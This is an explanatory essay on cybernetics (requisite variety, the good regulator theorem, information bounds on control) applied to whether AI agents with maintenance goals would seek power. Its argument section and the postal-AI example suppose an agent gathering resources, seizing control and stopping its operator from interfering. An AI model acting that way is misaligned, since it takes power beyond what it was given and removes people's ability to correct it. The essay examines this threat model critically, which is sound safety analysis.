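# Requisite variety, the good regulator theorem and AI maintenance goals

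## What is a maintenance goal, and why might it lead an AI to seek power?

A maintenance goal is to keep some condition true over time. Thermostats and autopilots have maintenance goals, and many jobs that people might give an AI agent involve them too, such as keeping a website online or a warehouse stocked. To judge whether these goals are safe to give to a very capable agent, we can draw on cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century science of control, and on a more recent debate about whether capable AI systems will seek power.

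Suppose a grower tells an AI agent to keep a greenhouse between 18 and 22 degrees Celsius until further notice. While the temperature is in that range, the agent cannot do any better, but it is never finished, because a heater setting that works at noon may be wrong by midnight. An achievement goal, such as "Bring the greenhouse to 20 degrees," is finished once the greenhouse reaches that temperature. A maximization goal, such as "Grow as many tomatoes as possible," is also never finished, but it has no ceiling, because a larger harvest would always be better.

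Software engineers have used this distinction for decades. *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (van Lamsweerde, 2001), a survey of how engineers specify what a system is for, separates "achieve" goals, which require a property to hold eventually, from "maintain" goals, which require it to hold in every future state unless some other property holds. The grower's "until further notice" is an exception of this kind. "Optimize" goals rank behaviours by how well they serve a softer target. *Quantifying the Progress of Goals in Intelligent Agents* (Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith, 2022) applies the distinction to software agents, using the example of a Mars rover that drops the goal of performing an experiment once it has performed it, but never drops the goal of holding enough charge to drive back to base.

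*Intention Progression with Maintenance Goals* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) represents a maintenance goal as a list of four items: a name, the condition to maintain, the plans that can restore it, and a time after which the agent should drop the goal. The grower has not specified that time.

### Regulators, disturbances and variety

The terms for describing what the greenhouse agent does come from cybernetics. The mathematician Norbert Wiener named the field in 1948 and defined it as the study of control and communication in animals and machines. Crutchfield, in *Requisite Complexity*, places it in a period when scientists were beginning to recognize complex systems as a subject in their own right. Cyberneticians hoped to describe a brain, a servo-mechanism and an economy in the same terms by studying how each behaves and ignoring what it is made of.

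W. Ross Ashby came to cybernetics from psychiatry. He was director of research at Barnwood House, a hospital in Gloucester, from 1947 to 1959, according to the list of his posts on ashby.info, which hosts his journals. There he wrote the field's best-known textbook, *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). In it he says his purpose is to find the principles that anyone must follow to restore normal function to a sick organism. He later became a professor at the University of Illinois, where Roger Conant worked in the Department of Information Engineering.

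*Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) sets out the parts of any act of regulation. The *regulator* is the part of a system that acts to keep a variable within limits. In the greenhouse, it is the AI agent. A *disturbance* is any event the regulator doesn't choose that tends to push the variable outside its limits, such as a frost or a door left open. The *good set* is the set of outcomes that count as success, which in the greenhouse are all temperatures from 18 to 22 degrees. By the paper's definition, a regulator is good if, for every disturbance, its action combines with the rest of the system to produce an outcome in the good set. The paper gives the example of an airport, where the control tower has to cope with snow, varying demand and mechanical emergencies.

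A similar example in Ashby's textbook is a water-bath that a thermostat holds between 36 and 37 degrees despite cold draughts and people putting cold objects into it. To compare two such baths, Ashby proposed exposing both to similar disturbances for a day and then looking at their temperature records. The better bath's record gives no clue to what happened that day. By the same test, the temperature log of a perfectly regulated greenhouse would look the same in a blizzard as in a heatwave.

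Ashby also pointed out that a system can pass this test in very different ways. A tortoise's shell blunts bites and blows without reacting to them, whereas a fencer without armour has to watch the opponent and parry each thrust. Thick insulation would protect the greenhouse passively, like the shell, whereas an AI agent protects it actively, like the fencer. The worry about power concerns active defence.

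*Variety* is the number of distinct states or moves available, often expressed in bits as a base-2 logarithm. If the greenhouse has a heater, a roof vent and a shade screen, each with two settings, the agent can choose among 8 combinations, or 3 bits of variety. The usable variety can be smaller than the number of possible combinations. Ashby gives the example of a traffic light whose three lamps could show 8 combinations but only ever show 4, so its variety is 2 bits.

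*Entropy*, Claude Shannon's measure, also takes account of how likely each outcome is. For outcomes with probabilities p, it is

H = −Σ p log₂ p.

A fair coin has two outcomes with probability ½ each, so its entropy is ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten is easier to predict, so its entropy is lower, at 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 ≈ 0.47 bits. A coin with two heads has an entropy of zero.

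The same calculation applies to the greenhouse. If one hourly reading in ten falls outside the range, the entropy of "inside or outside" is about 0.47 bits, and a regulator that keeps every reading inside the range reduces it to zero. Conant and Ashby count a regulator as more successful the lower the entropy of the outcomes. This measures only steadiness, so a greenhouse stuck at 5 degrees would also score zero. Ashby's textbook accordingly requires a regulator to hold the variable within close limits, and requires those limits to be the desired ones.

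Regulators also differ in when they act. A *feedback*, or error-controlled, regulator reacts after a deviation appears, as when a thermostat switches on the heater because the air has cooled. A *feedforward*, or cause-controlled, regulator senses the disturbance itself and acts before any deviation appears, as when an agent reads a frost warning and starts heating at dusk. Conant and Ashby thought feedback "primitive and demonstrably inferior" because the temperature has to change before the regulator can correct it.

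Wu and colleagues showed how foresight can help in a small simulation of a rover on a 20-by-20 grid. Its battery held 40 units, and each move used one. The reactive versions went to recharge when 20 units or fewer remained. The proactive versions compared the remaining charge with the number of moves needed to return to the depot. All versions visited every required location, but the proactive ones used less power. Prediction was easy because only the rover's own movement drained the battery. A greenhouse agent would have to predict the weather, and perhaps much else.

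### From upkeep to power

The argument that maintenance goals give an AI reasons to seek power has four steps.

1. **Steady performance needs varied responses.** A heater helps in a frost and is useless in a heatwave, so the agent also needs a vent or a shade screen, and for a power cut it needs something else again. Ashby's law of requisite variety makes the point general, by setting a minimum on the responses a regulator must have if it is to hold a variable steady against a given range of disturbances.

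2. **Steady performance needs a model.** A full set of responses does no good unless the agent picks the right one at the right moment, and for that its actions have to correspond in some way to what is happening in and around the greenhouse. The usual support for this step is the good regulator theorem, from which Conant and Ashby concluded that model-making had gone "from optional to compulsory".

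3. **Varied and unforeseen disturbances extend both needs to more of the environment.** The temperature depends on the weather, but it also depends on the electricity grid, the price of gas, the firm that services the heater and the people who walk in and out. An agent that is to be ready for trouble from any of these must model more of the world and be able to act on more of it.

4. **Over an indefinite horizon, this becomes an incentive to gain power.** Take a power failure that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening on any given day, independently of other days. It has a 0.7% chance of disrupting a job that lasts a week. Over ten years the chance that it happens at least once is about 97%. An agent with no end date therefore has a reason to prepare even for rare events: to store fuel, acquire money, secure its own electricity supply and perhaps stop people from interfering, the grower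 included.

The fourth step of the argument connects to the thesis of instrumental convergence. Tarsney (2025) describes this thesis in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* as the claim that power is useful for a wide range of final goals.

*Robustness and Resource Control* (Levinstein and Rushing, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of power. *Goal-robust power* is being placed to achieve one's own goal under many possible circumstances. If two people take a bus to the airport and only one has money for a taxi should the bus break down, that traveller has more of it. *Resource-control power* is the ability to allocate or withhold resources that matter to people, as a president or the head of a large corporation can. A backup generator gives the greenhouse agent goal-robust power and threatens nobody. Control of the town's electricity would give it resource-control power too. The fears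 about AI are mainly about resource control, so the fourth step has to explain why an agent preparing for trouble would go beyond the generator. Levinstein and Rushing find it predictable that an AI with goals would seek goal-robust power, but much less clear that it would seek resource-control power.

The argument draws on several literatures, and no single source proves all of it. The first two steps rely on results that Ashby and Conant developed with brains, autopilots and airports in mind. The third is largely an inference connecting those results to the last step, which comes from philosophy and AI safety, where the standard example is an agent that maximizes something. One step can also hold without the next. An agent might need many responses but nothing that deserves to be called a model, or it might model the weather in great detail without gaining any ability to change it.

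### The thermostat

Many people will find the conclusion hard to believe, and with good reason. The standard example of a system with a maintenance goal is a thermostat, which Crawford (2023) uses as a simple example of a machine with a goal. Its goal is to hold a given temperature, the same as the greenhouse agent's, but nobody expects a thermostat to take over the electricity grid.

Slime Mold Time Mold's *The Mind in the Wheel* (2025), a series of blog posts on cybernetics and psychology, turns this intuition into an argument. An agent that maximizes reward can never have enough, whereas a control system has nothing left to do once it has driven its error to zero. Control systems can overreact, oscillate or even explode, but the damage stays local. The series also responds to the idea of instrumental convergence. Dogs, squid and people don't spend all their spare time gathering resources,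 so perhaps an agent of this type seeks more power only when it lacks the means to correct its present errors. Animal behavior is weak evidence about a machine that could plan for decades, though humans can also plan far ahead and often spend their free time watching television instead of gathering resources.

In the scheduler that Wu and colleagues built, an agent takes no action when its maintenance conditions hold and it has no other goals, since they considered waiting the best way to preserve the current state. An Alignment Forum post, *Why modelling multi objective homeostasis is essential*, adds that bounded targets lower the stakes of any one deviation. If the agent is also designed on the assumption that its targets may change, it has less reason to plan indefinitely far ahead or to resist interruption.

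People who worry about instrumental convergence reply that a harmless-looking goal can still be pursued by dangerous means. *Shutdown seeking AI* (2024) gives the example of solving a maths problem, which looks safe but could, if the thesis is right, lead a capable system to adopt unsafe sub-goals. Slime Mold Time Mold partly agree. They warn against telling a controller to hold a rate of change steady. In their example, an AI told to keep the number of plants in a greenhouse doubling every week would soon need the whole universe. (One plant becomes about a billion in 30 weeks.) That instruction is framed as a maintenance goal, but it requires ever more resources, as a maximization goal would, whereas the grower's instruction doesn't require any such growth.

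Their other example, which is harder to dismiss, is a postal AI that minimizes delivery times. They write that it might stage a coup to stop anyone from sending packages, and would then be content to go to sleep. A reader of the blog asked why it wouldn't go on to control as much matter as possible, so that nobody could ever send a package again. The same question applies to the greenhouse. A thermostat has no error to correct at 20 degrees, but an agent that plans ahead may already treat the chance that the heating fails in January as an error.

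## What does the law of requisite variety prove?

The first step of the argument from upkeep to power rests on Ashby's law of requisite variety. Under this law, a regulator with a limited set of responses can reduce the number of different outcomes only so far. Ashby proved the law twice in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, first by counting cells in a table and then with Shannon's entropy. He returned to it in a 1958 paper, *Requisite Variety and Its Implications for the Control of Complex Systems*.

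### Ashby's game

Two players, D for disturbance and R for regulator, sit in front of this table:

| | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | b | **a** | c |
| **2** | **a** | c | b |
| **3** | c | b | **a** |

D moves first by choosing a row. R sees the choice and picks a column, and the outcome is the letter where the two cross. R wins if the letter is a. With this table, R can win every time by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. If R couldn't use column γ, D could win by choosing row 3.

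Very little is true of every possible table, so Ashby restricted the game to tables in which no outcome appears twice in the same column. This means R can't use the same move against two different disturbances and get the same outcome. For such a table with r rows and c columns, Ashby proved that there will be at least r/c different outcomes whatever R chooses.

The proof starts from R's strategy, which marks one cell in each of the r rows. An outcome appears at most once in each of the c columns, so it can fill at most c of the marked cells. Filling all r marked cells therefore takes at least r/c different outcomes. With 9 disturbances and 3 responses, for example, one outcome can cover at most 3 disturbances, so there must be at least 3 different outcomes.

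The greenhouse can reach this minimum. Suppose nine kinds of weather would each bring it to a different temperature if the agent did nothing, and the agent can cool it by 6 degrees, leave it alone or heat it by 6 degrees.

| Weather | Cool by 6 | Do nothing | Heat by 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 12 | **18** |
| 2 | 8 | 14 | **20** |
| 3 | 10 | 16 | **22** |
| 4 | 12 | **18** | 24 |
| 5 | 14 | **20** | 26 |
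| 6 | 16 | **22** | 28 |
| 7 | **18** | 24 | 30 |
| 8 | **20** | 26 | 32 |
| 9 | **22** | 28 | 34 |

No temperature repeats within a column, and the choices in bold leave three outcomes, all within the grower's range of 18 to 22 degrees. If the grower insisted on exactly 20 degrees, the agent would need nine responses, one for each kind of weather. The number of responses a regulator needs therefore depends on both the number of disturbances and the width of the good set.

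In some tables, R can't reach the minimum. Ashby illustrated his theorem with a 9-by-3 table in which five of the rows share no letters with one another. R therefore can't get below five outcomes, although the minimum is 9/3 = 3.

On a logarithmic scale, the division becomes a subtraction. If V stands for variety in bits, and O for the outcome, then

V(O) ≥ V(D) − V(R).

In the greenhouse, the nine kinds of weather have log₂ 9 ≈ 3.170 bits of variety and the three responses have log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits, which leaves at least 1.585 bits, or three outcomes. The law's usual slogan, "only variety can destroy variety", means that each extra bit of variety in the responses can remove at most one bit from the outcomes.

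### The entropy form

Counting disturbances gives a once-a-decade blizzard the same weight as an ordinary cloudy day. Ashby's second proof accounts for how often each disturbance occurs. In this proof, the disturbance D, the response R and the outcome E are random variables, and H(E|R) is the entropy that remains in the outcome once the response is known.

The no-repetition condition becomes H(E|R) ≥ H(D|R). In words, for any fixed response, the outcome varies at least as much as the disturbance does. The proof then has four steps:

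1. H(D) + H(R|D) = H(R) + H(D|R). By the chain rule for entropy, both sides equal the joint entropy of D and R.
2. H(R) + H(D|R) ≤ H(R) + H(E|R), by the no-repetition condition.
3. H(R) + H(E|R) = H(R,E), by the chain rule again.
4. H(R,E) ≤ H(R) + H(E), because the joint entropy of two variables is never more than the sum of their separate entropies (subadditivity).

Joining the two ends and rearranging gives

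H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R).

If the nine kinds of weather are equally likely, H(D) is 3.170 bits. The agent uses each response a third of the time, so H(R) is 1.585 bits. The weather determines which response it uses, so H(R|D) is zero. The outcome must therefore have at least 1.585 bits of entropy, which is the entropy of three equally likely temperatures.

H(R|D) measures how much the responses vary for reasons unrelated to the disturbance. An agent that chose between heating, cooling and doing nothing by rolling a die would have plenty of variety, but H(R|D) would equal H(R), so H(R) − H(R|D) would be zero. This difference is the *mutual information* between response and disturbance, the number of bits of information that each provides about the other. So a regulator can reduce the entropy of the outcome only to the extent that its responses track the disturbance.

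Ashby concluded that a regulator's capacity to regulate can't exceed its capacity as a communication channel. One of his exercises concerns a general facing ten enemy divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. The general's intelligence comes through ten signallers, who each send 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, at 2 bits a letter. That gives him 576,000 bits a day, less than 6% of the 10 million that complete regulation would require. Even with perfect intelligence he couldn't achieve complete regulation, because he can dictate only 360,000 bits of orders a day.

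The counting form and the entropy form can suggest very different needs for an agent. Suppose weathers 4, 5 and 6 share 90% of the time equally and the other six kinds share the remaining 10%. The agent would then do nothing nine times in ten, and H(R) would fall to about 0.57 bits, but the agent would still need a heater and a cooler for the other days. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), a paper on how people might lose control of AI systems, distinguishes *intrinsic variety* (what a system can do) from *effective variety* (what it will do), and takes Ashby's law to be about effective variety. That fits the entropy form, but an agent preparing for rare emergencies has to acquire intrinsic variety that it may hardly ever use.

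### When the environment does the work

The no-repetition condition excludes many real situations. In another of Ashby's tables, one response produces outcome a against four of the five disturbances, and a second produces it against the fifth. R therefore needs only two responses to secure that outcome every time, whereas without repetition it would need five.

Ashby extended the law to cover such cases. If an outcome can appear up to k times in a column, one outcome can cover up to k × c disturbances, so the minimum falls to r/(kc), or in bits

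V(O) ≥ V(D) − log₂ k − V(R).

Suppose a radio in the greenhouse plays one of 100 songs. Pairing each song with each kind of weather gives 900 disturbances, but the songs don't affect the temperature, so every temperature now appears 100 times in its column. The minimum is 900/(100 × 3), which is still three. Under the law, differences between disturbances therefore matter only if they would change the outcome when the regulator does nothing. The world's endless variety doesn't imply that a regulator needs endless responses.

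Physical buffering has the same effect. If thick insulation kept the greenhouse between 18 and 22 degrees in all nine kinds of weather, the agent would never need to act. Heylighen and Joslyn (2001) warn in *The Law of Requisite Variety*, on the Principia Cybernetica Web, that a popular version of the law, in which a controller needs at least as much variety as the disturbances, is false in general because it leaves out buffering. Their example is a bacterium that finds food and escapes many different poisons just by speeding up or slowing down its random movements. *Cybernetic Principles of Aging and Rejuvenation* (2014) accounts for buffering in the entropy form by subtracting a term B from the right-hand side, and calls H(R|D) the lack of requisite knowledge.

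*The Status of Requisite Variety* (Dewhurst, 1991) calls the law "a limited tautology" and warns that engineers who treat it as an empirical truth may overlook good designs. Ashby would have accepted part of this. He wrote that the law "owes nothing to experiment", since it is a theorem about how letters can fit into a table, and that in simple cases it hardly deserves stating. For example, a photographer with twenty subjects that each need a different camera setting must have a camera with twenty settings. Whether a particular environment satisfies the no-repetition condition is an empirical question, which the theorem can't settle.

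Variety is also different from strength. A heater with a hundred settings that each warm the greenhouse by less than a degree has more variety than the three responses in the table, but is useless in a frost. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes a heating system too weak for a blizzard as lacking requisite variety, which is a looser use of the word than Ashby's count of moves. *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (2014) treats the law's lack of a notion of scale as a limitation and proposes a generalization in which larger changes in the environment require larger responses.

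An agent could have a great deal of variety and little resource-control power, or the reverse. Ashby calculated that Hitler's control over Germany, considered as regulation, amounted to "just 1 man-power, and no more", though he added that the claim still needed testing. At most, this limits how many different decisions one person could make. An order to invade a country takes very few bits but has enormous effects.

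### How much is information worth?

The entropy form of the law shows that responses have to track disturbances. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (Touchette and Lloyd, 2000) proves a related bound on how much a controller can gain from information about the system it controls. Their longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), gives a second proof and more examples.

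In their setup, a system starts in state X, the controller takes an action C, and the system ends in state X′. An *open-loop* controller acts without any information about X, like a heater on a timer. A *closed-loop* controller's action depends on X. Their bound is

H(X) − H(X′) ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C).

The left side is the entropy that the controller removes. ΔH_open is the most entropy that any action could remove from any starting distribution without information about the starting state. I(X;C) is the mutual information between the starting state and the action.

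The proof starts with the occasions on which a closed-loop controller takes one particular action. On those occasions it does exactly what an open-loop controller that always took that action would do, except that the starting states are a selected group. It can therefore remove at most ΔH_open. Averaging over all the actions gives H(X|C) − H(X′|C) ≤ ΔH_open. Since H(X′) ≥ H(X′|C), H(X) − H(X′) is at most ΔH_open + H(X) − H(X|C), which is ΔH_open + I(X;C) by the definition of I(X;C).

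The simplest of Touchette and Lloyd's examples works like a coin that a controller can turn over or leave alone. If the coin is fair and the controller can't see it, neither action makes the result more predictable. A controller that can see the coin turns over every tail, so the coin always ends up heads. It uses one bit of information to remove one bit of entropy. If its sensor is wrong one time in ten, the coin ends up tails one time in ten, and 0.47 bits of entropy remain. The controller has removed 0.53 bits of entropy, which is also how much information the sensor supplied.

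Each of the greenhouse agent's three actions shifts every temperature by the same amount, so ΔH_open is zero. By the bound, the agent therefore needs at least 1.585 bits of information to reduce the entropy from 3.170 bits to 1.585. Knowing whether the weather is cold, mild or hot provides exactly that much and is enough, so the agent doesn't need to know which of the nine kinds of weather it is.

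A common summary of the result, that each bit of information reduces entropy by at most one bit, can mislead. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling*, an introduction to the theorem, describes a game in which a computer picks a random string of five bits and a player guesses it. If the guess is right, the computer outputs 00000, and otherwise it outputs its own string. A player who sees none of the bits can reduce the entropy of the output from 5 bits to 4.94. Seeing one bit lowers it to 4.85, two to 4.63, four to 2.83, and all five to zero, so the fifth bit of information removes 2.83 bits of entropy by itself. This is consistent with the theorem, which limits the total reduction and not the reduction from each successive bit. A blind guess can remove up to 1 bit if the starting distribution is favourable, so a player with five bits of information could remove at most 6, and the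 game has only 5 to remove.

Touchette and Lloyd also studied a system that drifts away from its target unless a controller keeps correcting it. They used the logistic map, a simple formula that produces chaotic sequences of numbers. Near one of their four targets, small errors grow by a factor of about 1.5 at each step, so the controller needs about 0.59 bits of new information per step to stop the errors from growing. In simulations of about 10,000 trajectories, the controller never did better than the theoretical limit. It came close when its sensor rounded off the readings, and did clearly worse when the sensor added random noise. The required rate depends on how unstable the system is and doesn't rise as the controller keeps running.

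### From a minimum to a motive

All these results set necessary conditions for regulation, but an agent can satisfy them and still fail. In the guessing game, a player who sees all five bits and always enters the opposite string has the maximum possible information but removes no entropy. In the greenhouse, an agent that could only heat by 6, 7 or 8 degrees would still have three responses, but it could not lower the temperature in a heatwave.

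A regulator can reach the minimum and still produce the wrong outcomes, like the greenhouse stuck at 5 degrees. An agent that could heat by 0, 6 or 12 degrees could reduce the nine kinds of weather to three temperatures, but they would be 24, 26 and 28 degrees. Touchette and Lloyd accordingly describe limiting entropy as necessary but not sufficient for control.

The inequalities also don't imply that an agent will want more variety than it has. Heylighen and Joslyn do recommend seeking more, reasoning that the variety of possible disturbances is unlimited, so we should always try to maximize our internal variety to be ready for anything. Ashby came close to the same advice when he explained why animals play and explore, which exposes them to more variety than they immediately need. He thought an organism should take in as much useful information as its regulator can handle, because only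 such information can block the disturbances that threaten it.

This advice makes sense for a regulator that can't yet counter every disturbance, but the greenhouse agent gains nothing from a fourth response if only the nine kinds of weather are possible. A fourth response would help if there were a tenth kind, a frost that would cool the greenhouse to 6 degrees, because heating by 6 degrees would only bring it to 12. Even then, the agent would have a reason to get a stronger heater only if it thought such a frost likely enough to justify the cost and had no cheaper remedy, such as insulation.

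## What does the good regulator theorem prove?

The second step of the argument from upkeep to power is that an agent needs a model of whatever it regulates. This step depends on a theorem that Conant and Ashby published in 1970. Engineers were already modelling the air traffic around New York and the hormones of pregnant sheep, but they saw modelling as only one of many ways to design a regulator. Conant and Ashby set out to prove that it was necessary. A proof would reassure designers that they weren't wasting their time, and would also show that the brain, which regulates the organism's survival, must model its environment.

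Conant and Ashby proved something much weaker than the title of their paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, but many writers have taken the title at face value. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) denies that the theorem supports machine consciousness, but accepts that it proves regulators need internal models. Thobani gives examples from psychology and robotics in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*. In one, the psychologist Martin Seligman and three co-authors cite the theorem as proof that the brain needs models that can simulate possible futures.

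### The theorem

Conant and Ashby first defined a good regulator as one that keeps every outcome in the good set. They also mentioned two other measures of success, the root-mean-square size of the outcomes and their entropy, and chose entropy for the theorem. Entropy has the advantage that it also applies to outcomes we can classify but not measure, such as the species of fish in a trawl. In the theorem, a regulator is *optimal* if it minimizes H(Z), the entropy of the outcome Z.

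Conant and Ashby found "model" harder to define. A tabletop replica of Chartres cathedral is clearly a model, but a relief map of Switzerland may exaggerate the heights, and a subway map may preserve only the connections between stations. They found no natural boundary between models and other things, and admitted that it might seem possible to make their title true just by adjusting the definitions. Under the definition they chose, a regulator models a system if the regulator's action is a function of the system's state. We can call such a regulator a *mapping model* of the system.

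The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator of a system has a mapping model of it. If S is the state of the system and R is the regulator's action, then

R = h(S)

for some function h. Anyone who knew h and the state of the system could say exactly what the regulator would do.

### A vent with four positions

Suppose the greenhouse has a rotating roof vent, and the wind leaves it facing north, east, south or west. The agent can then turn it clockwise by up to three quarter turns. If we number the directions 0 to 3 clockwise from north, the vent ends up facing

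Z = S + R (mod 4),

where "mod 4" means that the count goes back to 0 after 3.

| Wind leaves the vent facing | No turn | 1 quarter turn | 2 quarter turns | 3 quarter turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **North (0)** | **0** | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **East (1)** | 1 | 2 | 3 | **0** |
| **South (2)** | 2 | 3 | **0** | 1 |
| **West (3)** | 3 | **0** | 1 | 2 |

If the four directions are equally likely, an agent that always makes the same turn leaves 2 bits of entropy, as much as if it had done nothing. An agent that makes the choices in bold, R = −S (mod 4), always leaves the vent facing north, so the entropy is zero. No outcome appears twice in a column, so the law of requisite variety implies that a perfectly steady result requires all four responses. The good regulator theorem further shows that the simplest way to choose among them is a fixed rule that assigns one turn to each direction.

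The proof has two parts. The first is a lemma that the state of the system completely determines the outcome when the regulator is optimal. Suppose the agent follows the choices in bold, except that when the vent faces west it tosses a coin to choose between one quarter turn and two. The vent then ends up facing north seven times in eight and east one time in eight, so the entropy of the outcome is 0.54 bits. The entropy falls as the agent chooses the single turn more often, and reaches zero if it always does.

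The same change improves any regulator whose random choices in some state lead to two different outcomes. Shifting probability from the outcome that is less likely overall to the more likely one always lowers the entropy. If the two are equally likely, a shift in either direction lowers it. Such a regulator therefore isn't optimal, which proves the lemma.

Harwood's *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) explains why the shift works. If the two outcomes have a combined probability of q, the entropy of the whole distribution is the sum of three terms: the entropy of whether one of the two occurs, q times the entropy of which one it is, and 1 − q times the entropy of the remaining outcomes. The shift changes only the middle term, which falls because a choice between two outcomes becomes more predictable as the odds become more lopsided.

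The second part of the proof removes randomness that doesn't affect the outcome. Suppose the agent can also turn the vent all the way round. When the vent already faces north, the agent could toss a coin to choose between a full turn and no turn, and the vent would face north either way. This agent is optimal, but its action isn't a function of the state. Conant and Ashby called such a regulator unnecessarily complex. Replacing each coin toss with a fixed choice leaves the outcomes unchanged and makes the action a function of the state, which completes the proof.

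A designer can therefore ignore every policy that involves chance. With four states and four actions, that leaves 4⁴ = 256 mappings to search. Four of them are optimal, and each always leaves the vent pointing in a different direction. Conant and Ashby's proof assumes that all optimal regulators produce the same distribution of outcomes, which isn't true here, but they thought dropping the assumption would only complicate the argument.

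### When the model is a constant

Now replace the three-quarter turn with a spring latch that pulls the vent back to north from any position.

| Wind leaves the vent facing | No turn | 1 quarter turn | 2 quarter turns | Latch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **North (0)** | 0 | 1 | 2 | **0** |
| **East (1)** | 1 | 2 | 3 | **0** |
| **South (2)** | 2 | 3 | 0 | **0** |
| **West (3)** | 3 | 0 | 1 | **0** |

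An agent that releases the latch every time leaves no entropy, so it is optimal. Its action is a function of the state, since h(S) is "latch" for every S. The theorem therefore holds, and the agent has a mapping model of the vent. But the agent doesn't need to know which way the vent is facing, and nobody could work out the direction from its actions.

Thobani gives the example of a golfer on a green that slopes so that the ball always rolls into the hole. The golfer can hold the putter at 63 degrees wherever the hole is. The angle is a constant function of the hole's location, but it isn't a model of the location in any interesting sense.

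The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that the regulator must be "isomorphic" with the system. *Thoughts on the good regulator theorem* (2022) points out that this is the wrong word. An isomorphism normally preserves structure perfectly and works in both directions, so we could recover the state from the action. The theorem's relation works in only one direction, and by that standard even a constant is "isomorphic" to anything.

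The theorem also does not favour the constant policy over one that depends on the vent's direction. With the latch in place, the agent could look at the vent and use the latch only when the vent faces east, making no turn for north, two quarter turns for south and one for west. This policy involves no randomness either, so Conant and Ashby would count it as equally simple.

Whether a regulator must track the state therefore depends on the table. In the first table, no fixed action removes any entropy, so by Touchette and Lloyd's bound the agent needs 2 bits of information to remove 2 bits of entropy. In the second, the latch removes both bits without any information. To show that an AI agent must track some part of its environment, we would have to show that no latch is available, and the good regulator theorem does not help us do that.

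### "Every" and "good"

The 1970 paper is hard to read, which may help explain why its title is better remembered than its qualifications. The mathematician John Baez got stuck on its notation and offered his own guess at the core of the theorem in a 2016 blog post. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) wrote that the 1970 paper may have "the most misleading title and summary" he had seen on a maths paper.

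One complaint is that "every" in the title of Conant and Ashby's paper is too strong. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, note that the proof covers only optimal regulators that aren't unnecessarily complex, which Conant and Ashby also said a few lines after the proof. Thobani adds that a regulator without randomness may not be the simplest in practice, because removing noise from a machine can take extra work. These are fair corrections to the title, but they do little to weaken the argument about AI, since choosing randomly between equivalent actions gives an agent no advantage.

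The restriction to optimal regulators matters more for maintenance goals. The grower is content with any temperature from 18 to 22 degrees. If each degree counts as a separate outcome, an agent that could hold the greenhouse at exactly 20 but lets it drift within the range isn't optimal, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The theorem does apply if we count only two outcomes, "inside" and "outside" the range. But even then, an agent that lets the temperature leave the range one hour in a thousand when it could have prevented this isn't optimal, so the theorem doesn't apply to it even if the grower is satisfied.

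The theorem's definition of "good" is also a problem, as the greenhouse stuck at 5 degrees showed. A commenter on Wentworth's post imagined a city whose streets tend to fill with rubbish. A regulator that cleans them will sometimes fail, while one that does nothing always gets the same result. Suppose that cleaning works nine days in ten and fails on the tenth because of a strike. Cleaning every day then leaves 0.47 bits of entropy in the outcome. Doing nothing leaves the streets filthy every day, which has zero entropy, so the idle regulator is optimal by the 1970 definition.

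Another commenter replied that "good" here means good at keeping the outcome regular, and that Conant and Ashby never claimed that low entropy was the same as a desirable result. They did write that a mathematician could devise cases in which their three measures of success give different results. Thobani reports a more substantial defence from a reviewer, who suggested that they may have thought that confining the outcome to a narrow range was the hard part, and that where to put the range was a matter of choice. This is true of the first vent table, where an agent that can hold the vent facing south can just as easily hold it facing north. It is not true of the city, where the only perfectly steady outcome is the bad one.

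Entropy can also be made to reflect what people want. A construction from the same discussion attaches more coin flips to worse outcomes and counts the results of the flips as part of the outcome. Suppose filthy streets come with five flips and clean streets with none. Doing nothing then gives 5 bits of entropy every day. Cleaning gives 0.47 bits plus an average of 0.5 bits from the flips, or 0.97 in all, so cleaning has the lower entropy. The match with what people want is inexact, because the 0.47 bits of unpredictability still count against cleaning. Conant and Ashby's proof also doesn't cover this construction, because it requires the state and the action to fully determine the outcome.

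### What the regulator can see

Wentworth's most important technical objection is that the proof lets the regulator choose a separate response to every state of the system, which in effect gives it perfect information about that state. In the diagram that introduces the problem, the disturbance affects the system and the regulator separately, so the regulator might have little information about the system's state. Under the proof's assumption, an airport's controllers would have to know the position and fuel level of every aircraft.

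If the regulator takes S as its input, its output is unsurprisingly a function of S. Wentworth notes that a regulator could just copy its input to its output and still count as a model of a very complex system.

The theorem's conclusion can be false when the regulator's information is imperfect. Suppose the agent with the first vent table relies on a sensor that is right nine times in ten and otherwise shows the opposite direction. The agent can do no better than act as though the sensor were right, which leaves 0.47 bits of entropy. When the wind leaves the vent facing north, the agent usually does nothing, but one time in ten the sensor shows south and the agent turns the vent halfway round. The agent's action is therefore a function of the sensor's reading rather than the vent's direction.

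In Wentworth's first repair, the regulator receives data X, from which it could work out S exactly, instead of being given S directly. For example, if a camera shows the regulator both the vent and the clouds behind it, the simplest optimal regulator responds to the vent's direction and ignores the clouds. It behaves as though it had first worked out S and then discarded the rest of the picture.

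His second repair allows for imperfect information, and replaces entropy with *expected utility*, the average value of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities. For each reading x, the regulator picks the action r that maximizes

Σ P(s | x) U(r, s),

where the sum runs over the possible states s, and U(r, s) is the expected utility of taking action r in state s. P(s | x) is the *posterior*, the probability of each state given the reading. When the sensor shows north, for instance, the posterior is 90% north and 10% south.

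The proof relies on the fact that the reading affects the sum only through the posterior. Two readings with the same posterior therefore pose the same problem, and a regulator has no reason to respond to them differently. So the simplest optimal regulator's action is a function of the posterior. If the sensor also displayed its serial number, the agent would ignore it, because the number doesn't change the probabilities.

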